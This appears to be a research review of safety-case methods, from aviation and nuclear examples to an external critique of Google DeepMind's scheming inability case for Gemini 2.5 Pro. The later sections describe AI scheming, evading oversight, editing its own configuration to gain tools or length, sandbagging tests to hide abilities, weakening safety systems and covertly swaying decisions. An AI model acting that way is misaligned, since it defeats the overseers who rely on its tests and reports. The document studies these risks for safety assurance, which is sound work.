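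The three parts, compliance, behaviour and vulnerabilities, make up for each other's weaknesses. Bishop and colleagues say that compliance works well in stable fields, where following accepted practice is a good sign of safety, but does not always provide direct evidence of what a system does. In their nuclear example, the condition that the computer has to guarantee would typically not even appear in the compliance evidence. Claims about behaviour fill that gap. But a system that does what it should may also do something dangerous, so engineers also need to look for vulnerabilities. Compliance in turn gives assessors more reason to trust the test results behind the other two parts.

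Combining arguments reduces doubt by less than multiplying their individual doubts would imply. Bloomfield and Bishop describe research on using two separate arguments, or "legs", to support the same claim. If an assessor has 10 per cent doubt about each leg, the combined doubt is 1 per cent only if the legs fail independently. If there is a 5 per cent chance that both legs rely on the same wrong specification, the combined doubt cannot fall below 5 per cent, however strong the other evidence is. An argument from behaviour and an argument from compliance can easily share this mistake, because engineers often test and audit against the same document.

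### Whether a system is safe when nothing fails

Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, found a gap of this kind in its own safety assessment method. Aircraft manufacturers use ARP 4754 to work out what each system on the aircraft should do, and ARP 4761 to analyse what happens if it fails. Eurocontrol developed its method in the 1990s by adapting mainly ARP 4761, and included no equivalent of ARP 4754. As a result, Fowler and colleagues write, most assessments concentrated on equipment failures and not on whether the equipment's functions were the right ones. This focus worked well enough while the equipment mainly gave information to human controllers, but it became harder to defend as automation increased.

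Fowler and colleagues use a car's airbag to illustrate the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people a year would die in the front seats of cars without airbags, and 70 would die if every car had an airbag that never malfunctioned. Malfunctions add one death, for a total of 71. An analysis of failures alone would count the one death but none of the 30 lives saved, so it would give a reason not to fit airbags.

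It would also direct the engineers' attention to the wrong place. If the airbags were 10 per cent less effective when they inflated, they would save 27 people instead of 30, and three more would die. A 10 per cent increase in malfunctions would add only 0.1 deaths. Fowler and colleagues mention dangers that involve no malfunction, such as the danger to small children in the front seat and the danger from drivers who take more risks because they trust the airbag.

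Eurocontrol therefore extended its method. SKYbrary's *EUROCONTROL Safety Assessment Methodology (SAM)* (2025) describes two complementary parts. In the "success approach", assessors ask whether the system would be acceptably safe if nothing failed, and in the "failure approach", whether it would still be acceptably safe given that it will occasionally fail.

*The Generic Safety Argument* (Fowler, 2008), a set of training slides, applies this to a change in the minimum vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace. Above about 29,000 feet, the minimum had been 2,000 feet because altimeters in the 1960s were too inaccurate for anything less. Eurocontrol wanted to reduce it to 1,000 feet to make room for more traffic. The failure analysis covered errors by pilots and controllers, faulty equipment and mistakes in flight plans.

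Asking whether the airspace would work properly in normal conditions raised different problems. Eurocontrol had about four years of experience with the smaller separation over the North Atlantic, and ran simulations of 11 areas of European airspace over five years. The simulations showed that aircraft needed buffer areas where they crossed into airspace that kept the old separation, and that on-board collision-avoidance equipment gave more nuisance alerts. Both problems can occur without anyone making a mistake or anything breaking, so engineers who start from possible failures have little reason to look for them.

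The slides are weaker evidence than a comparison of the two methods would be, because Fowler rearranged the original safety case for teaching and does not report which problems a failure analysis alone would have missed. But the risk in normal operation was large enough to deserve its own analysis. A companion set of slides, *Success & Failure Approaches* (Fowler, 2008), gives a limit of 5 accidents per billion flight hours for the whole system and 2.5 for the system without failures, so up to half of the permitted risk could arise when everything worked.

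Peter Ladkin, an outside critic, argued in 2003 that Eurocontrol's safety case was flawed. The programme's managers replied that he had misunderstood the argument. Ladkin then examined the data they cited and concluded that it could not support their assumptions. His update, *The RVSM Pre-Implementation Safety Case*, adds that the case contained no argument about conflicts that collision-avoidance equipment could trigger among several aircraft. With flight levels only 1,000 feet apart, a pilot who obeys an instruction to climb away from one aircraft might approach another.

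Ladkin also pointed out that two years of operation could not confirm such a low accident rate. By the formula used earlier for test driving, it would take about 600 million flight hours without a collision to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 5 per billion hours.

Fowler uses the July 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, as an exercise in how a system can fail although its parts do what they should. The collision-avoidance equipment on both aircraft operated correctly, and one crew followed its instruction to descend. A controller who did not know about that instruction told the other crew to descend as well, and they obeyed. The example is imperfect because a ground warning system was out of service and the controller was alone and distracted. Still, making the airborne equipment perfectly reliable would not have resolved the conflict between its instructions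 and the controller's.

### Four categories of AI safety argument

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed four categories of argument for advanced AI in *Safety Cases*. They expected developers to begin with inability and to rely more on the later categories as AI became more capable. In each category, safety rests on a property of the model or its deployment:

| Category | Property | A risk it leaves out |
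|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. | Harm that needs no dangerous capability, such as bad medical advice |
| Control | Safeguards around the model would prevent a catastrophe even if it tried to cause one. | Harm through actions that the safeguards allow |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as its developers intend. | Accidents with a well-behaved model |
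| Deference | AI advisers with reliable judgement consider the model safe. | A risk that the advisers also overlook |

The same year, Balesni and colleagues applied similar ideas to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*. A developer could argue that a model cannot scheme or that it could not do serious harm by scheming, or could rely on control. Balesni and colleagues treated evidence of alignment, meaning that the model's goals match its developers' intentions, as additional support.

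These arguments cover only harm from scheming. A model that cannot scheme might still cause harm by helping a criminal who asks openly or by making a mistake.

A recent trial shows how easily such a mistake could be overlooked. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of their code. They studied the risk that the agent might scheme, partly because Google DeepMind had already published a safety case on scheming, based on its models' limited stealth and situational awareness. This was a sensible choice for testing a method. But a real company that chose its risks by which safety cases were available could show that its agent was not scheming and never ask whether it might misread a specification and let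 a robot arm move too fast. That would hurt a person standing next to the arm whether or not the agent was scheming.

The wording of the top-level claim excludes other risks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note that Clymer and colleagues defined a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal is a hazard only if it could do that much harm. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, which could cause psychological harm well below the threshold. A claim about catastrophes leaves out that harm, just as a claim that a pump is accurate leaves out the nurse's typing errors.

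Feakins and colleagues also object that the AI arguments depend too much on tests just before release. They write that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because they do not crash during tests. In Adelard's terms, AI developers have relied on claims about behaviour and given less attention to how they built the system. The alternative they sketch supports the claim that a model will not have a catastrophic impact by examining two hazardous events, deceptive alignment and help with weapons of mass destruction. They offer it only as an illustration, but a real case with that structure would also need a reason to believe that there were no other hazardous events to examine.

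### When a property covers hazards that nobody listed

A well-chosen property can cover dangers that no hazard list contains. Suppose a pump's sealed reservoir holds too little painkiller to kill any patient who might use the pump. The pump then cannot deliver a fatal overdose from that reservoir, whether through a typing error, a software fault, a jammed valve or a failure no engineer has imagined. The claim that no fuel could reach a hot surface on the Nimrod would have had the same advantage if it had been true.

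This is a good answer to the complaint that property arguments leave things out, but only if the property rules out the whole class of harm. The small reservoir rules out a fatal overdose from a single filling, but not air embolism. An overdose is still possible if a nurse can replace the reservoir too soon or a pharmacist can fill it with a stronger solution. The safety argument would have to rule out those possibilities separately or make a narrower claim.

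They also have to show that the system has the property without relying on another incomplete list. Bishop and Bloomfield mention exhaustive testing as one way to do so. A simple logic circuit with ten on-off inputs and no memory has only 1,024 possible input combinations, and engineers can test them all. Nobody can do this with a language model. Using a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, its users could write 10^400 different sequences of 100 words.

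An inability argument could in principle rule out a risk regardless of its cause. If a model could not give useful help with making a biological weapon, it would not matter whether the request came from a terrorist or a careless student, or whether the model was scheming. In practice, developers infer that a model lacks a capability from its performance on a limited set of tasks. If the people who choose those tasks overlook a way of making the weapon, the tests will not show whether the model can help with it.

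## What reviews of other safety cases found

Two reviewers who searched three published safety cases for faulty reasoning found 45 faults. Only two of the faults involved a risk not examined anywhere in the argument, and it was the same risk both times. The reviewers were judging the reasoning, not looking for missing hazards, so this low count doesn't show that omissions are rare. Later reviews of safety cases have relied mostly on published literature and interviews, which give no better count of omissions.

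### Forty-five faults in three arguments

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, started with eight public safety arguments from fields such as air traffic management, rail and nuclear engineering, and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers read each argument separately and noted any reasoning that seemed faulty, then met to agree on which faults were real.

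One was Eurocontrol's safety case for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft. Another was an argument that the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland, was stable enough to store radioactive waste safely for at least ten million years. The third was a preliminary study for a single safety case covering all the airspace of Eurocontrol's member states.

| Safety case | What the reviewers read | Faults | Found by both reviewers | Key evidence omitted | Interactions ignored |
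|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 9 pages of GSN | 29 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Opalinus Clay | 22 pages of prose | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole airspace | 2 pages of GSN | 14 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The other 38 faults were mostly irrelevant evidence and ambiguous wording. In the vertical separation case, for example, four statements supported a claim that there was enough evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three established only that someone had specified parts of the training. Crews could receive exactly the specified training and still be badly prepared. Dividing up the argument differently would not have fixed this, because the same claim would still have needed better evidence.

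Five faults were omissions of key evidence, which is not the same as omitting a risk. In the Opalinus Clay case, a panel of experts chose which uncertain scenarios to analyse. Greenwell and colleagues thought the safety case should have listed some of the scenarios the panel rejected and given the panel's reasons. Without this information, a reader could not tell whether any of those scenarios was a serious risk.

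The remaining two faults came from the structure of the argument. The whole-airspace study gave two alternative arguments that the airspace was safe, one divided by geographic region and the other based on the rules for the whole airspace. Neither covered interactions between regions, such as a controller handing an aircraft over to the next region. A handover could go wrong even if every region followed its own rules. Changing the structure did not help here, because the same risk was missing from both arguments.

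### What the reviewers could and could not see

The reviewers independently spotted the same fault in only 8 of the 45 cases. Part of the disagreement came from how they took notes. The vertical separation case repeated one faulty inference many times, and one reviewer marked every instance while the other stopped after the first few. But they also disagreed about substance. Each found two examples of ambiguous language in that case, and none of the examples matched.

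Both reviewers noticed that the airspace arguments ignored interactions between regions, but each of the five omissions of key evidence was noticed by only one reviewer. The numbers are small, but they fit Strigini's view that omissions give experts few signs to recognize. A list of regions, though, at least prompts a reader to ask how aircraft get from one to the next.

Reviewers' knowledge of the system also affects which problems they find. Greenwell and colleagues do not mention Ladkin's objection to the vertical separation case, which concerned conflicts set off by collision-avoidance equipment. A reader who knows logic but not aviation has little reason to think of it.

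The researchers combined their results with five general lists of fallacies to make a checklist of 33 fallacies for safety arguments. One is "arguing from ignorance", which means treating a lack of evidence against a claim as proof that the claim is true. Their example begins "All of the credible hazards have been identified", which is almost word for word the GSN standard's example of an assumption. By their definition, the reasoning is sound only if the safety case's writers can point to a thorough search that found no other hazards.

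Greenwell and colleagues planned to test whether the checklist helped students and engineers to detect faults. Ten years later, *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) reported that reviewers still worked by hand and needed expensive expertise. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explored using language models to review safety cases written in GSN. Checking the logic of an argument will not reveal most missing hazards unless the reviewer, human or model, also knows how the system could cause harm.

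### Surveys of practice

In a 2015 report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reviewed twelve uses of assurance cases in various fields, along with methods of evaluating such cases. Their second report, in 2017, considered what it would mean for assurance cases to "work" and identified seven claims that people make for the approach. One is that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, which would presumably mean that they miss fewer risks.

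The evidence for this is weak. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, a paper for a 2021 symposium, point out that the 2017 report relied entirely on published literature and interviews. Very little of that literature was systematic empirical research. Practitioners may well be right that writing a safety case makes them more thorough, but they cannot report hazards they never noticed.

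Sujan and colleagues reviewed safety cases across several industries for the Health Foundation, to see whether healthcare providers should adopt them. Habli and colleagues report that the reviewers also pointed out the lack of empirical evaluation. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists four common criticisms: too little guidance on building good arguments, confirmation bias, reliance on the regulatory culture, and difficulty in expressing uncertainty. Only the first is mainly about how authors construct the argument.

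Habli and colleagues cite Tim Kelly's 2008 article on whether safety cases were working for one recurring fault, an imbalance in skills between the people who develop safety cases and the people who assess them. This imbalance weakens the review and could let an omission through, however the argument is structured.

The most favourable evidence comes from a 2003 literature review by the Vectra Group on the perceived benefits and disadvantages of Britain's safety case rules. It found good support for the view that the rules improved how companies identified and controlled hazards, mainly because companies had to go through their systems methodically. Some had never examined their operations in such a structured way. This suggests that writing a safety case can uncover risks, although the review collected opinions rather than counts of hazards.

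### Leveson's case against safety cases

After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster in 2010, many people recommended safety cases to the United States. Nancy Leveson, who was advising the presidential commission on the disaster, studied them and argued against requiring them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). She later summarized the paper in *NYTimes* (Leveson, 2014), a system safety mailing-list thread named after a newspaper article.

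The main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A company that has to argue that its product is safe will look for reasons to think so. Leveson argues that reviewers have the same bias. If the objection is right, the bias could affect the argument's structure as well as its evidence, because the people writing the argument would tend to choose branches they expected to be able to support.

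Leveson prefers rules based on past experience, partly because they are easier for regulators to apply. Under a safety case regime, regulators have to judge whatever kind of argument a company chooses to make. One European regulator told Leveson that the systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand in detail, so the regulators accepted calculated accident probabilities. When Leveson asked how they could know whether the calculations were even reasonable, he had no answer.

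Staffing is also a problem. By Leveson's figures, Norway had about 100 people checking 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. An inspector responsible for about 58 installations could not examine a long argument about each one.

Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore safety case regime and later led the development of Australia's offshore regulator, answered the 2011 paper in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He agreed that confirmation bias was a real danger, but said this was why both countries had regulators rigorously challenge each safety case. He also argued that prescriptive rules do not avoid the difficulty of showing that something is safe, because they too rest on a claim that anyone who follows them will be safe.

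Wilkinson and Leveson are closer than they appear, because Wilkinson's answer to confirmation bias depends on skilled regulators with time to challenge the argument, and Leveson says some countries do not have enough of them. Neither measured how many omissions such a challenge finds.

Other engineers doubted that the bias was specific to safety cases. Ladkin (2014), in the same email thread, asked why the people who approve civil aircraft designs did not suffer from it "in spades". A contributor to a related discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and in safety case proceedings. He saw no systematic bias in how assessors worked under safety cases. Leveson replied elsewhere in the 2014 thread that a final report on work done under prescriptive rules was not what critics meant by a safety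 case.

The Boeing 737 MAX case supports Ladkin's position, because an approval process based mainly on compliance failed to catch an optimistic assumption about pilots. Abandoning safety cases would therefore not by itself prevent this kind of mistake.

Accident statistics do not settle the dispute. Leveson wrote in a 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objected that the paper gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support the claim. Leveson also pointed out that civil aviation has one of the best safety records without using safety cases, but wrote in the same thread that linking countries' accident rates to their methods of regulation was "dicey at best". Britain's good workplace safety record, for example, began at least a century before the country had safety cases.

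*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms are similar to the key problems that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod safety case. But Haddon-Cave recommended better safety cases, while Leveson opposed making them a regulatory requirement.

### A change of question at BlackBerry QNX

The best evidence on confirmation bias comes from BlackBerry QNX, which changed how it wrote its safety cases. The company makes an operating system for safety-critical products such as cars. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) reports that the company wrote safety cases for the system in 2010 and every year from 2012 to 2016, and that auditors accepted all of them. Each time, engineers expressed the argument both in GSN, for the auditors, and as a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that assigns probabilities to claims.

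For the 2018 safety case, QNX kept GSN but asked its engineers to look for defeaters in the claims, the evidence and the steps between them. In a safety case for an infusion pump's alarm, for example, an engineer might object that the alarm had failed on a real ward, that the sound meter in the test was faulty, or that a loud alarm is no use if the nurse is in another room. The engineers then tried to eliminate each doubt.

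This turned up more than 20 problems that the earlier safety cases had missed. QNX fixed some immediately, but others would take longer, and the company sent its certification body 13 requests for temporary exceptions.

One problem involved QNX's rule that programmers publish the results of an error-checking program whenever they submitted a code change for review. In earlier years, the safety engineers had asked whether programmers followed this rule, and both the programmers' answers and a random audit indicated that they did. In 2018 the engineers asked instead whether anyone could think of a time when the rule had not been followed. Some programmers said that people did not always publish new results when they resubmitted a revised change. They had been worried about this for some time but had had no good opportunity to raise it.

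This supports Leveson's view that looking for evidence of safety can hide problems. It also suggests that prescriptive rules have the same weakness, because the misleading question was whether people were following a required process.

QNX reported this comparison itself, and it was not a controlled experiment. The company did not repeat the old questions in 2018, so some of the problems might have been found anyway, or might not have existed in 2016. Hobbs's three detailed examples are about procedures and test quality, not hazards missing from the argument. Changing the question probably helped, since programmers described concerns they already had, but the results do not show how many omitted risks it would find.

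### Diagrams, tables and prose

Hobbs also ran an experiment on whether the notation of a safety case affects the structure of its argument (*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, 2015). He later cited this paper as "some evidence" that using GSN leads to confirmation bias. But QNX used GSN again in 2018, when it found the problems it had missed earlier, so the instructions to authors may matter more than the notation.

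Controlled experiments in computer security have compared diagrams with other formats, with mixed results:

- *Tables and diagrams.* *Model comprehension for security risk assessment* reports two experiments in different countries, with 69 and 83 participants. People who used tables answered questions about threats and vulnerabilities more precisely and completely than people who used diagrams.
- *Text and graphics.* Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, compared written and graphical notes on the same type of diagram. People understood both equally well, but those with graphical notes spent 23 per cent less time on each task.

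The advantage of tables over diagrams may not apply to GSN, because GSN boxes already contain text. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi describe experiments in which master's students understood tables better than diagrams made of icons, and they investigated whether text labels would make diagrams easier to follow.

A more basic limitation is that these experiments tested whether people could understand the information they were given, whereas a reviewer also has to notice what is missing. A clear table could make omissions easier to spot, because an empty cell stands out, but it could also make an incomplete list look finished.

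Greenwell and colleagues found two faults in 22 pages of prose and 43 in 11 pages of GSN. This does not show that prose is better, because the arguments covered different systems and the two GSN arguments were preliminary. GSN may also make faults easier to see, because it separates each claim from the evidence for it.

### Why nobody has compared the structures directly

No published study appears to have had people argue the safety of the same system by hazard, by process and by property, then counted the risks each argument missed. The whole-airspace study happened to compare two structures, but it was preliminary and both arguments missed the same risk. The York comparison of two approaches to wheel-brake software did not count missed risks.

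Habli and colleagues say such studies are scarce because companies rarely publish their safety cases, there is little funding for this research, and managers are unlikely to pay for the same safety work twice. They warn that safety cases could face "a crisis of legitimacy" without better evidence that they are effective and worth their cost. They think researchers should compare safety cases with other safety work that companies could spend the money on, but they do not conclude that safety cases are useless.

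Habli and colleagues give an example of a suitable study, which would compare a GSN safety case, a detailed hazard log and the records that DO-178C requires. Researchers would first examine how well each helped engineers understand and control the ways software could contribute to hazards, then count safety events caused by software over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for conventional aircraft brakes but might reduce accidents and other safety events for an aircraft that taxis by itself, where engineers have less experience to draw on.

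Even that study might not answer the question, because serious failures are rare. If a system fails once in 10 million hours and a fleet flies a million hours in five years, there is a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures. Halving the failure rate would raise that chance only to 95 per cent. An easier experiment could remove known hazards from finished safety cases and count how many of the omissions reviewers noticed under each structure.

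## Google DeepMind's scheming inability case and its external review

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable model. They argued that it could not cause severe harm by scheming because it was too poor at hiding its actions and at understanding its own situation. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) independently worked out how such a model could cause severe harm and compared the results with DeepMind's argument. Some of the ways they found did not require the model to hide its actions or understand its situation.

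### Why a schemer would need two abilities

Google later summarized the argument in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The main threats were that a model might sabotage its developer's code, research or decisions. To cause severe harm in these ways, it would need two abilities:

- *Situational awareness* is the ability to work out relevant details of the setting in which the model is running, and to use them. A basic level would be enough.
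- *Stealth* is the ability to get around oversight. The model would have to match the most skilled humans.

If severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one is safe. With H for the ability to cause severe harm, S for enough stealth and A for enough awareness, the argument is:

H → (S and A)

not S, or not A

therefore not H

The argument is valid, and it still works if an assessor is wrong about one of the two abilities in the second premise. Suppose the assessor has 20 per cent doubt that the model lacks stealth and the same doubt that it lacks awareness. If the two doubts are independent, the chance that it has both abilities is 4 per cent. There is no similar protection against an error in the first premise, that severe harm requires both abilities. If the assessor has 10 per cent doubt about that premise, the argument cannot support more than 90 per cent confidence,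 however badly the model does on tests.

The first premise is therefore the side-warrant for the whole case, and DeepMind gave little evidence for it. For awareness, it cited expert consensus. Barrett and colleagues read the two sources DeepMind relied on. One, by Ajeya Cotra, supports the claim that deliberate scheming takes some awareness, but does not specify how much. The other, by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, also describes failures that need no awareness, such as a model learning to get a high score without doing the intended task.

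In its argument about stealth, DeepMind compared the model with an employee. It argued that companies' ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging them, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill. DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for this, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph on it in the paper.

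### What the sixteen tests measured

DeepMind used five challenges to test stealth and eleven to test situational awareness. In a stealth challenge, the model has to achieve a devious goal without raising suspicion. In one, the model works in customer support and must resolve as many requests as possible while following the company's rules. Breaking the rules saves time, but an overseer occasionally checks for violations and penalizes them.

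In most of the awareness challenges, the model has to notice something about its own set-up and change it. In one challenge, for example, a setting limits how much the model can write at a time, but the task needs a longer answer. The model can succeed only if it notices the limit and changes the setting.

Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives the results for a preview version from March 2025. The model made 50 attempts at each of the eleven awareness challenges and never succeeded on eight of them. Its best result was 42 per cent, on a challenge in which it had to give itself access to more tools. It rarely succeeded on three of the five stealth challenges, but did about as well as people on the other two, succeeding in about 44 and 35 per cent of attempts.

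These results support the awareness half of the argument better than the stealth half. Google seems to have relied more on awareness too, since elsewhere in the report it attributes the low risk of severe harm to the model's limited situational awareness.

Fifty failures do not prove inability, though. A model that succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts has about an 8 per cent chance of failing 50 times in a row. If it had 20 opportunities in real use, it would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An overseer might notice failed attempts before one succeeds, but this depends on the quality of the oversight, not on the model's inability.

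Barrett and colleagues also count the eleven awareness challenges as only about three distinct tests, because nine of them test whether the model notices that it must edit a configuration file. At least six of the eight challenges on which the model never succeeded must therefore have been of this type.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model without awareness is twice as likely to fail a challenge completely as a model with it. Eight independent failures would then favour a lack of awareness by 256 to 1 (2⁸). If the eight failures count as only three independent failures, the ratio drops to 8 to 1.

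The reviewers rated the evidence in words because they thought numerical estimates would be too subjective. They judged the tests to give moderate support to the claim that the model could not do these tasks reliably, and weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. A model with good situational awareness may still fail to edit a configuration file because it is bad at using the tools.

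### How the reviewers worked

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. They came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI. The work had seven steps:

1. They studied safety cases, the CAE notation and Assurance 2.0, a method that requires authors to deal with every credible doubt that could change the conclusion.
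2. Each of them read DeepMind's safety case alone and wrote down any doubts.
3. They examined its scope and purpose, and checked its structure and logic.
4. They built a model of the system that the safety case was supposed to cover.
5. They brainstormed risk pathways and developed four of them in detail.
6. They weighed the test results, checked the cited literature and looked for counterexamples.
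7. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

The third step showed that some important terms were undefined. DeepMind did not say how bad harm must be to count as "severe", so the reviewers set their own threshold: a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties. DeepMind also said the case applied to "internal deployment" but did not specify whether this meant its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The second reading would put the model much closer to products that billions of people use.

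The reviewers' model of the system has eleven components in four layers:

| Layer | Components |
|---|---|
| People | The person who sets the task; the person who reviews the work |
| Coordination | The software that runs the model as an agent; the software that assembles its prompts; memory |
| Inference | The language model |
| Controls and tools | Access rules; the connection to tools; safety monitors; logs; incident response |

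They say that DeepMind tested only one of the eleven, the language model. This slightly overstates the problem, because according to *Gemini 2.5*, the tests gave the model extra software to help it reason, reflect and plan, and the awareness challenges let it act on a computer. But the tests did not include the memory, permissions and human reviewers that the model would have in daily use at Google, and most of the awareness challenges took place in a single session.

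### Risk pathways outside the argument

The four pathways that Barrett and colleagues developed differ in how much they depend on the abilities that DeepMind tested:

| Pathway | Must the model be misaligned? | Does it need stealth and awareness? | How plausible the reviewers thought it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model weakens safety systems, and a later model takes advantage | Yes | Awareness, probably; stealth, generally not | Low to moderate, but rising |
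| People rely on AI so much that they lose understanding and control | No | Neither | High without strong oversight |
| A model causes severe harm directly | Yes | Both, but less than DeepMind assumed | Low to medium-high, depending on the harm |
| An employee's mistake lets a model cause severe harm | No | Helpful but not necessary | Moderate without extra defences |

In one of the reviewers' examples, the danger comes from ordinary unreliability. An AI coding assistant changes the settings of an online service. The change looks reasonable and passes the automatic checks, and a human reviewer approves it. Later, under normal variations in traffic, the new settings cause a failure that spreads to airlines, hospitals and payment companies. The assistant hid nothing and had no goal of its own, so testing its stealth would not have revealed the danger.

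**Growing over-reliance** takes longer. A team first uses a model for small jobs, such as checking code or writing documentation. The work is good, so the team gives the model more freedom and checks it less. Eventually the model writes most of the software, and nobody on the team understands the code well enough to notice when something goes wrong. This can happen even if the model always does what its developers intended. Testing the model before it is in use cannot detect this problem, because the change happens in the people who use it.

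Google's safety framework treated misuse by people and misalignment of the model as separate risks. The reviewers point out that neither category covers cases in which both contribute, and they could not tell whether DeepMind meant to include such cases. An infusion pump argument has the same kind of gap if it covers each of two alarms separately but not both at once. None of the reviewers' four pathways is mainly about the combination of misuse and misalignment, so they identified the gap without showing how serious it is.

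**Abilities from outside the model** are the most direct challenge to DeepMind's argument. A model may be bad at working out its situation but have documents, search results and memories that describe it. It could then fail every awareness challenge on its own but have enough awareness to scheme once it is connected to Google's internal systems. The reviewers argue that the software around the model can also make up for some of its lack of stealth.

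DeepMind's argument does not have to cover all of these risks, because its safety case mostly concerns severe harm through scheming, which excludes honest mistakes and over-reliance. In an April 2025 paper, DeepMind researchers, including five of the safety case's authors, had already listed mistakes and interactions among many AI agents as separate categories of risk, so DeepMind was aware of at least some of them.

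But the top-level claim in DeepMind's diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", is broader. After Phuong explained its intended scope, the reviewers understood the broad wording to be intentional. DeepMind had assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. On that reading, mistakes and over-reliance are omissions, because the claim covers them but no branch examines them. On the narrower reading they are out of scope, but a manager who saw only the diagram could easily think the argument had dealt with them. Abilities that come from tools and memory are in scope on either reading.

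### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

DeepMind's comparison with employees depends on the claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues give two main counterexamples.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. The reviewers cite an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

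At both companies, someone had access to a powerful system and the usual checks did not stop a bad change, so nobody needed to hide anything. The reviewers conclude that a misaligned AI with the same access might not need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans.

Knight Capital is a weak example because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. CrowdStrike passes that threshold but might not meet DeepMind's standard. In the April 2025 paper, DeepMind researchers described severe harm as "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and did not set an exact threshold.

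Both cases were also accidents, whereas DeepMind was mainly concerned with sabotage. An accident shows that one harmful change can get through ordinary checks, but it doesn't show that sabotage is easy, because a saboteur has to find a change that will do great damage and keep reviewers from suspecting why it was made. A saboteur who could pass such a change off as a mistake would have to hide only the intention behind it. That might take some stealth, but DeepMind gave no evidence that it would take as much as the most skilled humans have.

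### The three counter-cases

**Tests.** The first counter-case is that DeepMind's tests cannot establish that the model lacks stealth and awareness. The tests cover a narrow range of challenges, but the main problem is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. A model that was good at deceiving people might hide that ability by failing, and it would then score the same as a model that could not deceive anyone. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did not rule it out. Google has since paid more attention to it for at least some risks, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

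Sandbagging also weakens the backup in DeepMind's argument. A model that deliberately failed the stealth tests could also deliberately fail the awareness tests, so the two doubts would not be independent. If there were a 10 per cent chance that the model had both abilities and was hiding them, the combined doubt would be at least 10 per cent, rather than the 4 per cent that assumes independence.

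Barrett and colleagues add that systems that can cause severe harm often have to keep their probability of failure to around one in a billion. Testing alone cannot show that a system meets this limit, as is also the case for aircraft software.

The second counter-case, on human oversight, disputes DeepMind's comparison between an AI system and an employee. An AI system can work faster than people can check it, and many copies of one model may make the same mistake at once. Reviewers get tired, trust automated work too readily and ignore alarms that go off too often. A company also has a financial reason to check less. In DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time.

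If AI systems help write the software that monitors them, the oversight is no longer independent of them. A safety case that relies on oversight would then need evidence about who wrote and checked the monitoring software.

The third counter-case, on process, is that tests of a product are not enough without evidence about the organisation that makes it. It lists four things the safety case does not cover: how DeepMind controls changes to the model, how it protects the tests themselves, who has the authority to stop a release, and whether the people responsible are competent and free to raise concerns.

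Change control mattered in practice because Google ran the stealth and awareness tests on the March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, while *Gemini 2.5* applies the conclusion to versions up to 17 June. The safety case was meant to remain valid for the model's immediate successors for four months. The reviewers point out that DeepMind would have been trying to improve planning and awareness of context during that time, because both make a model more useful. The safety case did not specify any measurable sign that it had expired.

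### Research paper or basis for a decision

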